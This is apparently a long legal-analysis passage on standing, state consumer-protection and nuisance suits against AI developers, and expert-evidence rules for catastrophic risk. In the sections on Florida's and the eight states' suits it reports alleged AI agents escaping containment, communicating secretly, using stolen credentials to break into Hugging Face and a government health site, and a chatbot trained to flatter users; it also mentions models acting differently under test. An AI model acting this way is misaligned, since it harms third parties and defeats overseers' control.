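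Hunt answered that he had special expertise in AI risk and a record of campaigning on it. He cited decisions in which, he said, Hawaii's supreme court had accepted such a connection as enough. The judge replied that federal courts apply a stricter test, under which expertise is not a personal stake. She relied partly on a 1988 case in which the Ninth Circuit had called a plaintiff's computer expertise irrelevant. Under this rule, the people best able to explain a technical danger gain no right to sue from understanding it. They can still testify, but only in a case brought by someone who has that right.

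On redress, Hunt had argued that OpenAI dominated the market and that relief against a major contributor should be enough. OpenAI pointed out that other companies offered comparable AI systems in Hawaii, and the judge agreed that Hunt had not explained how an order against one company would solve the problems he described.

Which of them was right depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose that five developers each create the same small, independent chance of a catastrophe. Stopping one would remove about a fifth of the danger, which would benefit anyone at risk. But if the other four took over its customers and research, the danger might not fall at all. Hunt was in a weaker position than a plaintiff in this example, because the order he wanted covered only Hawaii, and a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe could do so from anywhere.

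OpenAI had also argued that AI safety is a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. If a federal court accepted this argument, no plaintiff could get around it by pleading a better injury. The judge declined to decide the question, because the case had already failed and an amended complaint might make the argument irrelevant. *Hunt* therefore leaves some room for a later plaintiff. It also gives little guidance on the risk of human extinction, because the judge analysed other kinds of injury.

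She allowed Hunt to refile by 8 October, except on a claim under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which imposes duties on the state, not on private companies. Hunt filed a new complaint and asked for an order restraining the use of AI in Hawaii. *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, reported that on 9 October the judge told OpenAI to reply. A week later, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported that the company had repeated its main objections that possible future harms are not an injury and that an order against OpenAI would not prevent them. The judge had not yet ruled on the request.

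In dismissing Hunt's first attempt, the judge quoted Cousart v. OpenAI, a 2024 California case in which Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that AI might well raise grave concerns for society, but that the plaintiffs "are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting." Cousart was mainly about the alleged theft of personal data to train AI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Beat Proposed Class Action Over Web Scraping* (2024) reports that Chhabria's two-page order criticised the lawyers for long and meandering complaints. The claims rested on California's unfair competition law and other state laws, as *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024) notes. Chhabria gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file a better version. His order is a warning against mixing policy arguments into a lawsuit, and weak authority for the idea that courts can never consider a catastrophic risk from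 AI.

### Courts that opened the door

Hunt's best precedent was Massachusetts v. EPA, in which Massachusetts and other plaintiffs challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that these emissions were a small part of a worldwide problem and that other countries' emissions would continue. The Supreme Court let the case proceed by five votes to four. It reasoned that rising seas were already taking the state's coastal land and that rules slowing the loss a little would benefit the state, even though nobody could say how much they would reduce warming.

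The judge in *Hunt* gave a sound reason for distinguishing *Massachusetts v. EPA*. In that case, Congress had specifically authorised challenges to the agency's decisions, and someone who uses such a procedural right to protect a concrete interest does not have to meet the normal standards for immediacy and redress. Hunt had no such statute to rely on. He was also a private citizen, whereas the Supreme Court had said that a state deserved "special solicitude" in the analysis. The dangers also differ. Climate damage accumulates, so a small cut in emissions prevents a small part of it. A catastrophe that any one of several developers could cause cannot be partly prevented in this way, so a plaintiff can claim only that an order would make it less likely.

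In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights decided Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland. An association of older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The European Convention on Human Rights allows complaints only from victims, and the court does not let people sue simply on the public's behalf. The court set a high threshold for individuals, who had to show that climate change exposed them to harm of high intensity and that they had a pressing need for individual protection. None of the four women met it, although the court accepted that heat was affecting their lives.

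The association could sue. The court reasoned that climate change is a common concern, that organisations are often the only practical way for people to defend their interests against it, and that current decisions will burden later generations. An association can therefore sue if it is lawfully established, has the relevant purpose, and genuinely represents people whom climate change threatens. It need not show that any particular member would qualify to sue alone. The court also ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had not set a proper limit on its national emissions. It left Switzerland to choose the remedy.

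In American federal courts, by contrast, an association that sues for its members must normally show that at least one of them could have sued individually. If the danger is too diffuse for any single member to sue over, forming an association does not help. The Swiss women would probably have lost under that rule.

It is harder to say whether the Strasbourg approach would help with other technologies. The court confined its reasoning to climate change, where it could rely on decades of scientific assessments and states had already agreed that the danger was real. Most physicists disagreed with the collider's opponents. Suing through an association might have given the opponents the right to bring a case, but they would still have had to convince the court that the danger was real. Advanced AI falls in between, since some of the people who build it have publicly warned that it could cause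 human extinction, but there is no agreed estimate of the chance.

### People not yet born

If humanity died out, most of the loss might fall on people who would otherwise have lived later. They would have the most difficulty meeting the American standing test, because someone who does not exist has no actual or imminent injury. Living children are the closest substitute, but they have also had trouble establishing standing. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a group of young people lacked standing in a climate case, according to Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Grants Motion to Dismiss* (2026). A director of the organisation said the decision "closes the courthouse doors" on children, who bear the heaviest burdens of a crisis they did not create.

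Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed law professors across the English-speaking world and found that the professors wanted far more legal protection for people in the distant future than they thought existing law provides. Respondents also tended to see a reasonable legal basis for giving future generations standing in at least some cases. The survey is useful evidence that the idea is respectable within the profession, but much weaker evidence of what courts will do, because trial judges, unlike professors, have to apply the Supreme Court's test for standing.

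Standing for future people would also require somebody to speak for them, and it is not obvious who should. Opponents of a collider could claim to protect future generations from destruction, and physicists could reply that those generations would benefit from the knowledge. The same dispute would arise over AI that might cure diseases but might also escape human control. A court could appoint a guardian, as courts do for young children, but a child's guardian has one identifiable person to consider and usually some idea of what that child needs.

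### How strict the test should be

Defenders of strict standing argue mainly from the separation of powers. Elected officials are supposed to decide how much risk a society accepts, and voters can remove them if they decide badly. If plaintiffs needed no personal stake, people who lost in the legislature could ask a judge for the same thing. Hunt's suit fits this description quite well. He sued after his bills failed, and his list of remedies, which included changes to OpenAI's governance, looked more like a regulatory programme than a court order. The argument is weaker against the suit's underlying legal claims, because judges routinely decide whether products such as ladders are defective, and this is not generally seen as usurping the legislature.

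Strict standing rules also protect courts and researchers from having to deal with many weak claims. Almost anyone can describe a chain of events that ends in disaster, and if that were enough to sue, any opponent of a laboratory could keep it in litigation for years. But courts can also dismiss a complaint whose alleged facts do not make the claim plausible, or end a case before trial when one side has no real evidence. These methods take longer, but they require the judge to explain what is wrong with the claim.

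A less familiar advantage of the rule is that a dismissal for lack of standing leaves the scientific question open, which can prevent a bad case from doing lasting damage. Wagner, Sancho and Hunt represented themselves. Wagner and Sancho, who sued over the collider, also filed some of their papers late and produced little evidence on the question that decided their case. If a court had held a trial and declared the collider safe on that record, later judges might have cited the finding against better-prepared plaintiffs.

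The rule binds the federal government as well as outsiders with unusual theories. In April 2025 the US government sued Hawaii to stop it from suing fossil fuel companies in state court, and Hawaii sued the companies the next day. A year later Gillmor, the judge in the first collider case, dismissed the government's complaint for lack of standing in the *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026).

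The strongest counterargument is that the political process may fail for the same reasons that make a catastrophic risk dangerous. Posner thought voters find such risks too strange to take seriously, and people not yet born cannot vote. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Juliana v. United States, another climate case brought by young people. The majority accepted that climate change was injuring some of them, but held that a court could not design and supervise the national plan they wanted. Judge Josephine Staton dissented, comparing the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences while an asteroid approached. She argued that a court should not need a complete solution before acting against a threat to the nation's survival.

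The asteroid comparison is persuasive when the danger is as visible as an asteroid. It is less persuasive when most experts reject the plaintiff's theory, but a judge who relaxed the rule for the visible danger would find it hard to refuse this plaintiff without examining the science. A sensible compromise would still require a credible threat but let plaintiffs support it with evidence, and would count a meaningful reduction in risk as a remedy even if some risk remained. Neither change would have allowed the collider suit to succeed, but they might help a plaintiff who sued all the leading developers of a dangerous technology and had serious scientists as witnesses.

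Congress could make some of these suits possible without waiting for the Supreme Court. Yu and Hutson concluded that results in federal AI cases depend less on where AI has done harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise. If Congress let citizens enforce a mandatory review of hazardous projects, like the one Posner considered, plaintiffs could use the more relaxed standards for immediacy and redress that helped Massachusetts in its suit against the EPA. They would still need an injury of their own. The Ninth Circuit ruled in Wagner's case that even a plaintiff who complains of a missing procedure must show a credible threat of harm.

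Plaintiffs can also avoid the federal test by suing in a state court. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes organisations that did so under California law, against five developers at once.

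## State-law suits to halt AI development

Nine state attorneys general had already sued OpenAI when those organisations filed their suit on 12 November 2026. Florida sued in June and the other eight states in October. All of these plaintiffs rely on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and want a judge to restrict the development of new AI models.

State statutes let an attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, sue on the public's behalf. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, therefore needs no personal stake in the case, but he has to show that OpenAI is breaking Florida law. Attorneys general can also demand evidence before they sue, a power Walter Wagner did not have when he challenged the Large Hadron Collider with little evidence. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after one of its experimental models broke into several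 computer networks (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

### What each claim requires

Florida relies mainly on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which allows injunctions and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state's lawyers set out the tests they have to meet:

- A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment.
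- A practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. Another Florida decision asks whether the injury is substantial, whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it, and whether benefits to consumers or competition outweigh it.
- A practice is unconscionable if consumers had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the seller.
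- A public nuisance is an annoyance to the community or a harm to public health. Florida also alleges that OpenAI acted unreasonably and injured rights that the public shares.

Catastrophic risk fits best under unfairness and nuisance claims, because they let a judge consider how dangerous the conduct is. A deception claim depends on what the company told its customers, so a developer could defeat it by accurately describing the dangers of its systems, without making them safer.

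California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". A practice that violates another law counts as "unlawful", so a court can forbid conduct that amounts to a public nuisance, for example, as unfair competition. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's supreme court held, in California Medical Association v. Aetna, that an organisation meets this requirement if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as that spending is separate from the costs of the lawsuit. A year later the US Supreme Court took a much stricter view for federal courts, ruling that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing", so spending that lets a group sue in a California court may not be enough in a federal one.

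Nuisance law is an awkward fit even for suits that get into court. Judges developed it for blocked roads and polluted water, and they disagree about whether it applies to products. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. The California ruling helps explain why the AI plaintiffs focus so heavily on what executives knew.

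### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June. Most of the complaint concerns ordinary users of ChatGPT. Florida alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and collected children's data without their parents' consent, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. In claiming that ChatGPT's design is defective, the state also argues that the defendants knew, by their own account, of the danger of human extinction and released the product anyway. Florida asked for remedies including damages, penalties, better warnings and limits on collecting children's data, but did not ask the court to halt development.

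OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) notes that Florida's complaint refers to violations of a federal law on children's online privacy. Florida had disclaimed any federal claim and said it cited the privacy law only to show what counts as unfair in Florida. In September the federal court sent the case back to state court. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the judge found no federal jurisdiction and held that "complete preemption" did not apply. Under that doctrine, a few federal statutes dominate their fields so thoroughly that courts treat state claims in those fields as federal ones. OpenAI can still argue in state court, as an ordinary defence, that federal law overrides a particular claim.

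On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would make OpenAI stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and approval, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and stop the chatbot from using first-person language (WPTV, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026). Uthmeier argues that because the statute expressly authorises injunctions, the state has to show only that it will probably win, and does not have to prove irreparable harm, which is usually part of the test. Even if the court agrees, Florida still has to show that developing a model without outside approval probably breaks Florida law.

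Most of the new evidence concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the motion, OpenAI was training agents to keep trying even when they had no legitimate way to finish a task. Groups of them broke into an internal program, used it to exchange messages and eventually reached the internet. OpenAI fixed that weakness, but agents launched on 8 July soon found the messaging method again. More than 500 of them then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its staff could not stop the attack even by destroying some of their own servers. Florida also cites an agent that gained access in June to an Australian government website containing private healthcare information. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until August, and told the Australian government in September.

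OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models three days before the motion. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Florida Phoenix, in a story WLRN published as *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, that training would resume only when the company was confident in its additional safeguards, and that policies should cover the whole industry and "not just one company". The pause makes an emergency order look less urgent, but OpenAI can end it at any time, and courts are generally reluctant to drop a case because a defendant has voluntarily stopped the conduct at issue. Hindustan Times reported in mid-November that the motion was still pending, and the court had announced no ruling by early December.

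A temporary injunction is supposed to protect the final relief a plaintiff is suing for, but Florida's complaint did not seek a system of outside approval for new models. The agent incidents do not fix this weakness in the motion. Florida can answer that it asked the court to end every practice that violates the statute and listed inadequate safety testing as one of them. An order to test ChatGPT properly would follow naturally from that allegation, but an order covering every future model goes much further.

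### The eight states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. Each state filed in its own court, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The attorneys general, who come from both major parties, argue that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they want damages, civil penalties and changes to the chatbot. They also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves, unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values.

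Much of the states' evidence is about conversations with ChatGPT. Arizona, for instance, alleges that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to agree with users so readily that this overwhelmed its safety guardrails. Kansas's attorney general also told the court about agents that hacked companies and developed secret ways of communicating, according to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). The agent incidents support a ban on self-improving models much better than the conversations do. If a chatbot flatters a suicidal teenager, a judge has good reason to require changes to the chatbot but little reason to restrict research on systems that no teenager will use.

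Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that no system is perfect, that it has introduced protections for different ages, and that it will work with states on industry-wide policies. None of the eight courts had announced a decision on self-improving models by early December.

Suing separately gives the states eight chances to win. A loss in Kansas would not bind Arizona, and because OpenAI develops its models for the whole country, one sufficiently broad order could affect them nationwide. The company could also face eight different definitions of a self-improving model, and no single trial judge could reconcile them.

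### The nonprofits' suit

In San Francisco, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX. According to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, they allege the companies have broken California's Unfair Competition Law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with these dangers, the kind of loss the California Supreme Court accepted in 2023.

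Common Dreams reports that the groups' lawyer, former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, argues that a company creates a public nuisance if it builds and releases AI that it knows could cause a catastrophe. The groups want the court to stop all five companies from developing or releasing new models. Existing chatbots would stay available, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

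Meta declined to comment on the day of the filing, and the other companies did not immediately respond. The court had not ruled by early December. If the defendants manage to move the case to federal court, they will gain little by arguing there that the groups lack standing, because a federal court that agrees normally has to send the case back to state court.

This suit is the most direct test of whether state law can restrain a catastrophic risk, because the groups' case centres on that risk. The groups are also suing five leading developers together, which partly answers the objection that defeated Hunt's complaint, that an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to continue.

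### What the companies' warnings prove

The AI plaintiffs can quote the people they are suing, whereas the collider's opponents had to persuade a judge that most physicists were wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits cite in their complaint Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite the 25 percent chance of a disastrous outcome that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in 2025. Florida quotes Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 and wrote that the company was not on track to reduce to an acceptable level the risk of losing control of AI.

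Courts generally allow a plaintiff to use a defendant's own statements against it. OpenAI's statements about the danger therefore make it hard for the company to argue that the danger is imaginary or was unforeseeable. A warning from a former employee, such as the researcher Jacob Coxon, is weaker evidence against the company because Coxon no longer spoke for it.

Knowing about a risk still isn't the same as breaking the law. An operation is not unlawful just because the surgeon warned that it could kill the patient. Florida's unfairness test would require the court to weigh the danger against the benefits, and executives who warn about AI usually also expect it to do enormous good. Amodei's figure also describes AI's future as a whole, not the effects of Anthropic's next model, and he could believe that other developers cause most of the danger.

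The warnings can even weaken a deception claim, because a company that has publicly said its technology might destroy civilization is hard to accuse of hiding that risk. Florida can reply that parents saw advertisements about homework and teenage safety and never read Altman's interviews. That is a good reply for claims about children's use of ChatGPT, but it doesn't do much to support a request to stop training new models.

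Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has asked for this kind of order, writing in the motion that the defendants have "publicly endorsed" the injunction (Engadget, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, 2026). Five days earlier, Altman had told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. That statement supports a rule for every developer. A company can consistently want such a rule and object to an order that stops it alone, just as a factory owner may favour industry-wide pollution limits without volunteering to close first.

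If courts treat executives' warnings about AI as admissions of fault, executives will have a reason to stop giving them. The public would then lose information about risks that outsiders have trouble assessing. A judge could limit this effect by accepting a warning as evidence of what a company knew, but requiring other evidence that its precautions were inadequate.

The agent incidents are more useful for that purpose. They show that OpenAI lost control of systems it was testing, sometimes without noticing, and that a fix failed within weeks. Outsiders such as Hugging Face suffered intrusions. These harms are still far from human extinction, and experts disagree about how likely extinction is. But a judge would not have to predict extinction to order stronger containment during training or prompt reports of break-ins. The plaintiffs need that prediction mainly to justify stopping development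 altogether.

### What an order could achieve

A state court can order a company within its jurisdiction to stop doing something anywhere in the world, but that doesn't settle whether Florida's law covers what engineers do in California. In its June complaint, the state asked the court to end unlawful practices in Florida. In September it limited its request about minors to Florida, but not its request for a ban on developing unapproved models. OpenAI could object that the Constitution restricts a state's power to regulate commerce elsewhere. The Supreme Court read that restriction narrowly in 2023, when it allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions in other states, but that law concerned sales within California.

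A ban on selling unapproved models in Florida would be easier to defend, but it would not cover dangers that arise during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so during OpenAI's training and testing. Geography is less of a problem for the nonprofits because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in or near San Francisco.

A judge would also have to define what the companies may not build. Injunctions must describe the forbidden conduct in reasonable detail, because a company that disobeys can be punished for contempt. If "new model" includes every update, the order could block a repair that makes an existing model safer. If the order covers only "more capable" models, someone has to choose how to measure capability. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but a better training method can produce a stronger model with the same computing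 power. Test scores are closer to the abilities people worry about, but a model may improve at biology and not at chess. A developer also can't learn about a model's dangerous abilities until after training it.

The eight states' wording is even harder to apply. Models that write code already help to build their successors, so a judge would need to decide how much help counts as self-improvement. There is also no agreed test for alignment with human values. Florida's request avoids some of these problems by leaving approval to an independent third party, but the court would have to choose that party and tell it what level of risk to accept, or else the third party would be making the main decision.

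Courts have supervised complicated technology companies before. A 2002 judgment in the Microsoft antitrust case set up a committee of three software experts, one of them chosen by Microsoft, who could inspect the company's source code and monitor its compliance. A judge could appoint similar monitors for an AI developer and require reports on large training runs. The Microsoft case suggests that courts can give monitors access but may struggle to get quick compliance. Microsoft took years longer than planned to produce technical documents for its competitors, and the court extended parts of the judgment. AI monitors might also have to recognise a danger nobody had seen before, whereas Microsoft's monitors were checking compliance with negotiated terms.

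Even if fully obeyed, a court order would bind only the defendants. A win for Florida would leave OpenAI's American competitors free to continue, and a win for the nonprofits would stop five developers but none in China. The Trump administration has cited competition with China as a reason to avoid large-scale AI regulation. How much time an order would gain depends on how quickly the remaining developers could catch up and whether they take more or less care. Governments could use even a few months to prepare, so a pause could be useful despite this uncertainty. But the uncertainty makes an indefinite halt harder to defend than a temporary one with clear conditions for ending it.

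### Federal law and free speech

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, so developers have no comprehensive federal rules to invoke against these suits. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws, but that recommendation does not bind courts. A future federal statute could block the suits, or it could set national standards and let states enforce them. Its effect would depend largely on whether it overrode only AI-specific laws or also general laws against unfair practices.

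The First Amendment's protection of speech is a more immediate obstacle to some of the orders. Families of people shot at Florida State University in 2025 have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman. One victim's widow disputes the company's First Amendment defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has also argued in these cases that a chatbot is not liable for criminals' use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In late November, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss the claims, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. If Florida's courts agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, the state would lose its defective-design claim, though its unfair-practices claim could survive.

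Free speech is a strong defence against an order barring ChatGPT from using the word "I", because the state would be dictating what a company publishes. It is a weaker defence against limits on training. A developer could argue that building a model is part of producing speech, and some courts have treated computer code as speech. But a rule to keep agents from breaking into other companies' computers targets the agents' actions rather than their speech.

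Uthmeier has already faced this kind of objection. In 2025 a federal judge refused to order Snapchat to keep children off its service, finding that the Florida law requiring it was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*). An appeals court later let Florida enforce the law while the litigation continued. General consumer-protection statutes are less vulnerable to this objection than a law written for social media, but a judge can still find that a particular order restricts too much speech.

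### Whether legislatures have already decided

Defenders of strict standing argue that elected officials should decide how much risk a society accepts, and critics can make the same argument against these suits. In Florida, for example, the state's AI bills had stalled before Uthmeier sued. *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America* describes the suit as parallel to the bills because both would require OpenAI to obtain parents' consent.

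The plaintiffs reply that legislatures have already acted. Florida's deceptive practices statute requires courts to read it liberally, and it has no list of permitted technologies. Legislators choose broad words like "unfair" partly because they cannot predict every harmful practice, and a court that exempted AI would be adding an exception they did not write. Failed bills are also ambiguous evidence, because legislators may have opposed the policy, run out of time, or thought that existing law was enough.

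This reply is convincing for false advertising, and for careless testing that has already let agents attack other companies. It is less convincing for a permanent system that requires developers to get approval before training a model. Legislatures that want such a system usually create an agency, give it a standard and a budget, and let companies appeal its decisions. A court using a general statute would have to invent all of this. The court could more reasonably impose a short pause, tied to specific failures the plaintiffs had proved, and leave the legislature to decide whether to replace it with a licensing law.

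## How judges learn the science, and how well

If Florida's case against OpenAI reaches trial, the state will have to explain why the company's agents broke out of their test environment and whether more capable ones could do it again. In American trials, expert witnesses give such explanations, and each side chooses and pays its own. The experts usually write reports before the trial, and the opposing lawyers question them under oath. Lawyers look for experts who agree with their client and stay calm under pressure. A judge may therefore hear one expert on each side even when specialists would divide ninety-nine to one on the question.

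The judge first decides whether each expert is reliable enough to testify. At trial the other side's lawyer cross-examines the expert, and the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides whom to believe. Cross-examination is good at exposing a hidden payment or a conflict with the expert's earlier publications, but worse at exposing a flaw in a statistical method, because the lawyer has to understand the flaw and then explain it to beginners while a confident expert disputes every question.

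Judges normally rule on injunctions without a jury, so in most suits to stop a dangerous technology, the same judge screens the evidence and weighs it. Many judges screen less strictly when they do both, and less strictly still when a request for a preliminary injunction leaves them little time.

### The test for expert evidence

The Supreme Court set the modern test in 1993, in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals. Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed studies of more than 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused such defects. The families' experts relied on animal tests, chemical comparisons and a reanalysis of the published data, and the lower courts excluded them because other scientists did not generally accept those methods. The Supreme Court told federal judges to look more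 broadly at whether a method is scientifically valid, and suggested several factors:

- **Testing.** Can anyone test the theory, and has anyone done so? The Court drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would prove it wrong.
- **Peer review.** Have other specialists checked the work, usually before a journal published it?
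- **Error rate.** How often does the technique give a wrong answer, and do any standards control its use?
- **General acceptance.** Do most scientists in the relevant field accept the method?

The justices called the inquiry flexible and the list incomplete. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that he was "at a loss" to know what falsifiability meant here, and suspected that some trial judges would be too. When the case went back to the appeals court, the families lost again, partly because none of their experts had studied the drug's effect on limbs before being hired to testify.

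Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the general test for admitting expert testimony. Under the amended text, as quoted by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the side offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case.

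The phrase "more likely than not" entered the rule in December 2023. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* explains that judges previously had to find this standard in case law, and that *Daubert* mentioned it only in a footnote. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) notes that many courts had let juries decide whether an expert's opinion had a sufficient basis, although the judge should decide that. The new wording does not guarantee stricter results. Another firm, Proskauer, cites a pet food case in which the judge considered it and still admitted the experts.

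The rule also remains very general. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra 2024) describes the drafting committee's six years of work on the change. The geneticist Eric Lander, who was helping to lead a White House review of forensic evidence, wanted the committee to put detailed reliability standards in an explanatory note. Capra told him that notes could only accompany an amendment, and Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma" as an excuse to write one. It could not, because notes may only explain changes to the text.

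A judge in a catastrophic risk case has to distinguish the probability that an expert's method is sound from the probability of the disaster. The rule on expert testimony requires the method to be probably sound, but the disaster itself can be unlikely. An engineer may testify that a dam has a one in a thousand chance of failing this year if the calculation is reliable. A lawyer who conflated the two probabilities could ask the judge to exclude every expert on an unlikely catastrophe.

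Rule 702 binds only federal courts, but expert testimony in the state-court suits against AI developers will face similar screening. Florida adopted the *Daubert* standard in 2019. California judges exclude speculative expert opinions under the state's own test, and still ask whether a new scientific technique is generally accepted.

### Why the factors fit catastrophic risk poorly

The Daubert factors worked well for Bendectin because millions of women had taken the drug, and researchers could compare their children with the children of women who had not. Researchers have no similar comparison for the claim that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, and the only direct way to test that claim is to run the collider.

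Scientists can sometimes test for a catastrophic risk indirectly. CERN's physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years at energies above the collider's without destroying the planet. Critics replied that black holes from natural collisions would fly off into space, whereas some from a collider might move slowly enough for the Earth to trap them. The physicists then pointed to very dense stars, which would stop even fast-moving black holes and have survived. A judge could follow this exchange by asking what each step assumes. The *Daubert* factors would not help much, because they give little guidance on how to judge a chain of inferences.

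Error rates raise a different problem. Researchers can measure how often a fingerprint examiner is wrong by testing the examiner on prints from known people, but nobody has checked a forecast of human extinction against the result. A judge may still find error rates for parts of the argument. For example, an AI developer could have testers plant dangerous actions and count how many its monitoring system misses. That figure would bear directly on Florida's complaint about containment, but it would be less informative about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

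General acceptance depends on which experts the judge counts. Most people qualified to assess a collider share the conflict of interest that Posner saw in Brookhaven's reviewers, and they would also do most of the peer review. In AI, many of the best-informed experts work for developers, and their evidence may be confidential. A judge who discounted them for their interest in the company, and outsiders for not having seen its systems, would have no expert to rely on. The final ruling in *Daubert* made this worse for challengers by favouring experts who had studied the question before the lawsuit, because in a new field those experts often work for the developer.

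Estimates of unprecedented events usually come from models, which critics can attack under almost every factor. *Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test*, a National Law Review opinion piece opposing a guide to climate science for judges, objects that studies attributing weather events to emissions rely on simulations of a world that never existed. They do, but a judge who treated that as decisive would have to reject most estimates of unprecedented dangers. It is more useful to ask how well the same models reproduce events that did happen. There is a long record for checking climate models, but very little for checking a model of how an AI system might escape human control.

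These problems affect both sides, because an expert who testifies that the chance of disaster is negligible has no error rate either. But if the judge excludes every expert, the plaintiff normally loses, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Strict screening therefore favours whoever wants to go ahead with the risky activity, even when the judge applies it evenly. Judges would do better to admit expert testimony on points the experts can support, such as whether a containment system has failed before, and to exclude estimates of the overall probability of catastrophe that nobody can derive from evidence.

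### How well judges understand the factors

Rehnquist's suspicion was correct. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges, chosen to represent the country. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening experts. But when interviewers asked them to explain the factors, only about 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability and about 4 percent error rate. They did far better on peer review and general acceptance, which are less technical.

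The survey probably makes judges look worse than they are in court. A judge who cannot define falsifiability for an interviewer may still think to ask an expert, "What would change your mind?" Judges prepare for a hearing by reading both sides' arguments, and some of those surveyed sat in states that had not adopted *Daubert*. The results are also 25 years old.

In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) came closer to testing the work judges actually do. They asked 144 Florida trial judges to read about a hostile workplace lawsuit and a study that the plaintiff's psychologist wanted to present. Some judges read about a sound study. Others read about a version that lacked a control group, had a second difference between the groups that could explain the result, or was run by someone who knew which participants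 were in which group and could have influenced them. The researchers also varied whether the study had passed peer review.

The differences between the sound and flawed versions of the study had no detectable effect on whether the judges would admit the evidence. About 17 percent would have let the psychologist testify. Because so few admitted the evidence in any version, the experiment had a limited ability to detect a preference for the sound study. More importantly, the judges had no opposing lawyer to point out the missing control group, as a competent one would in a real hearing.

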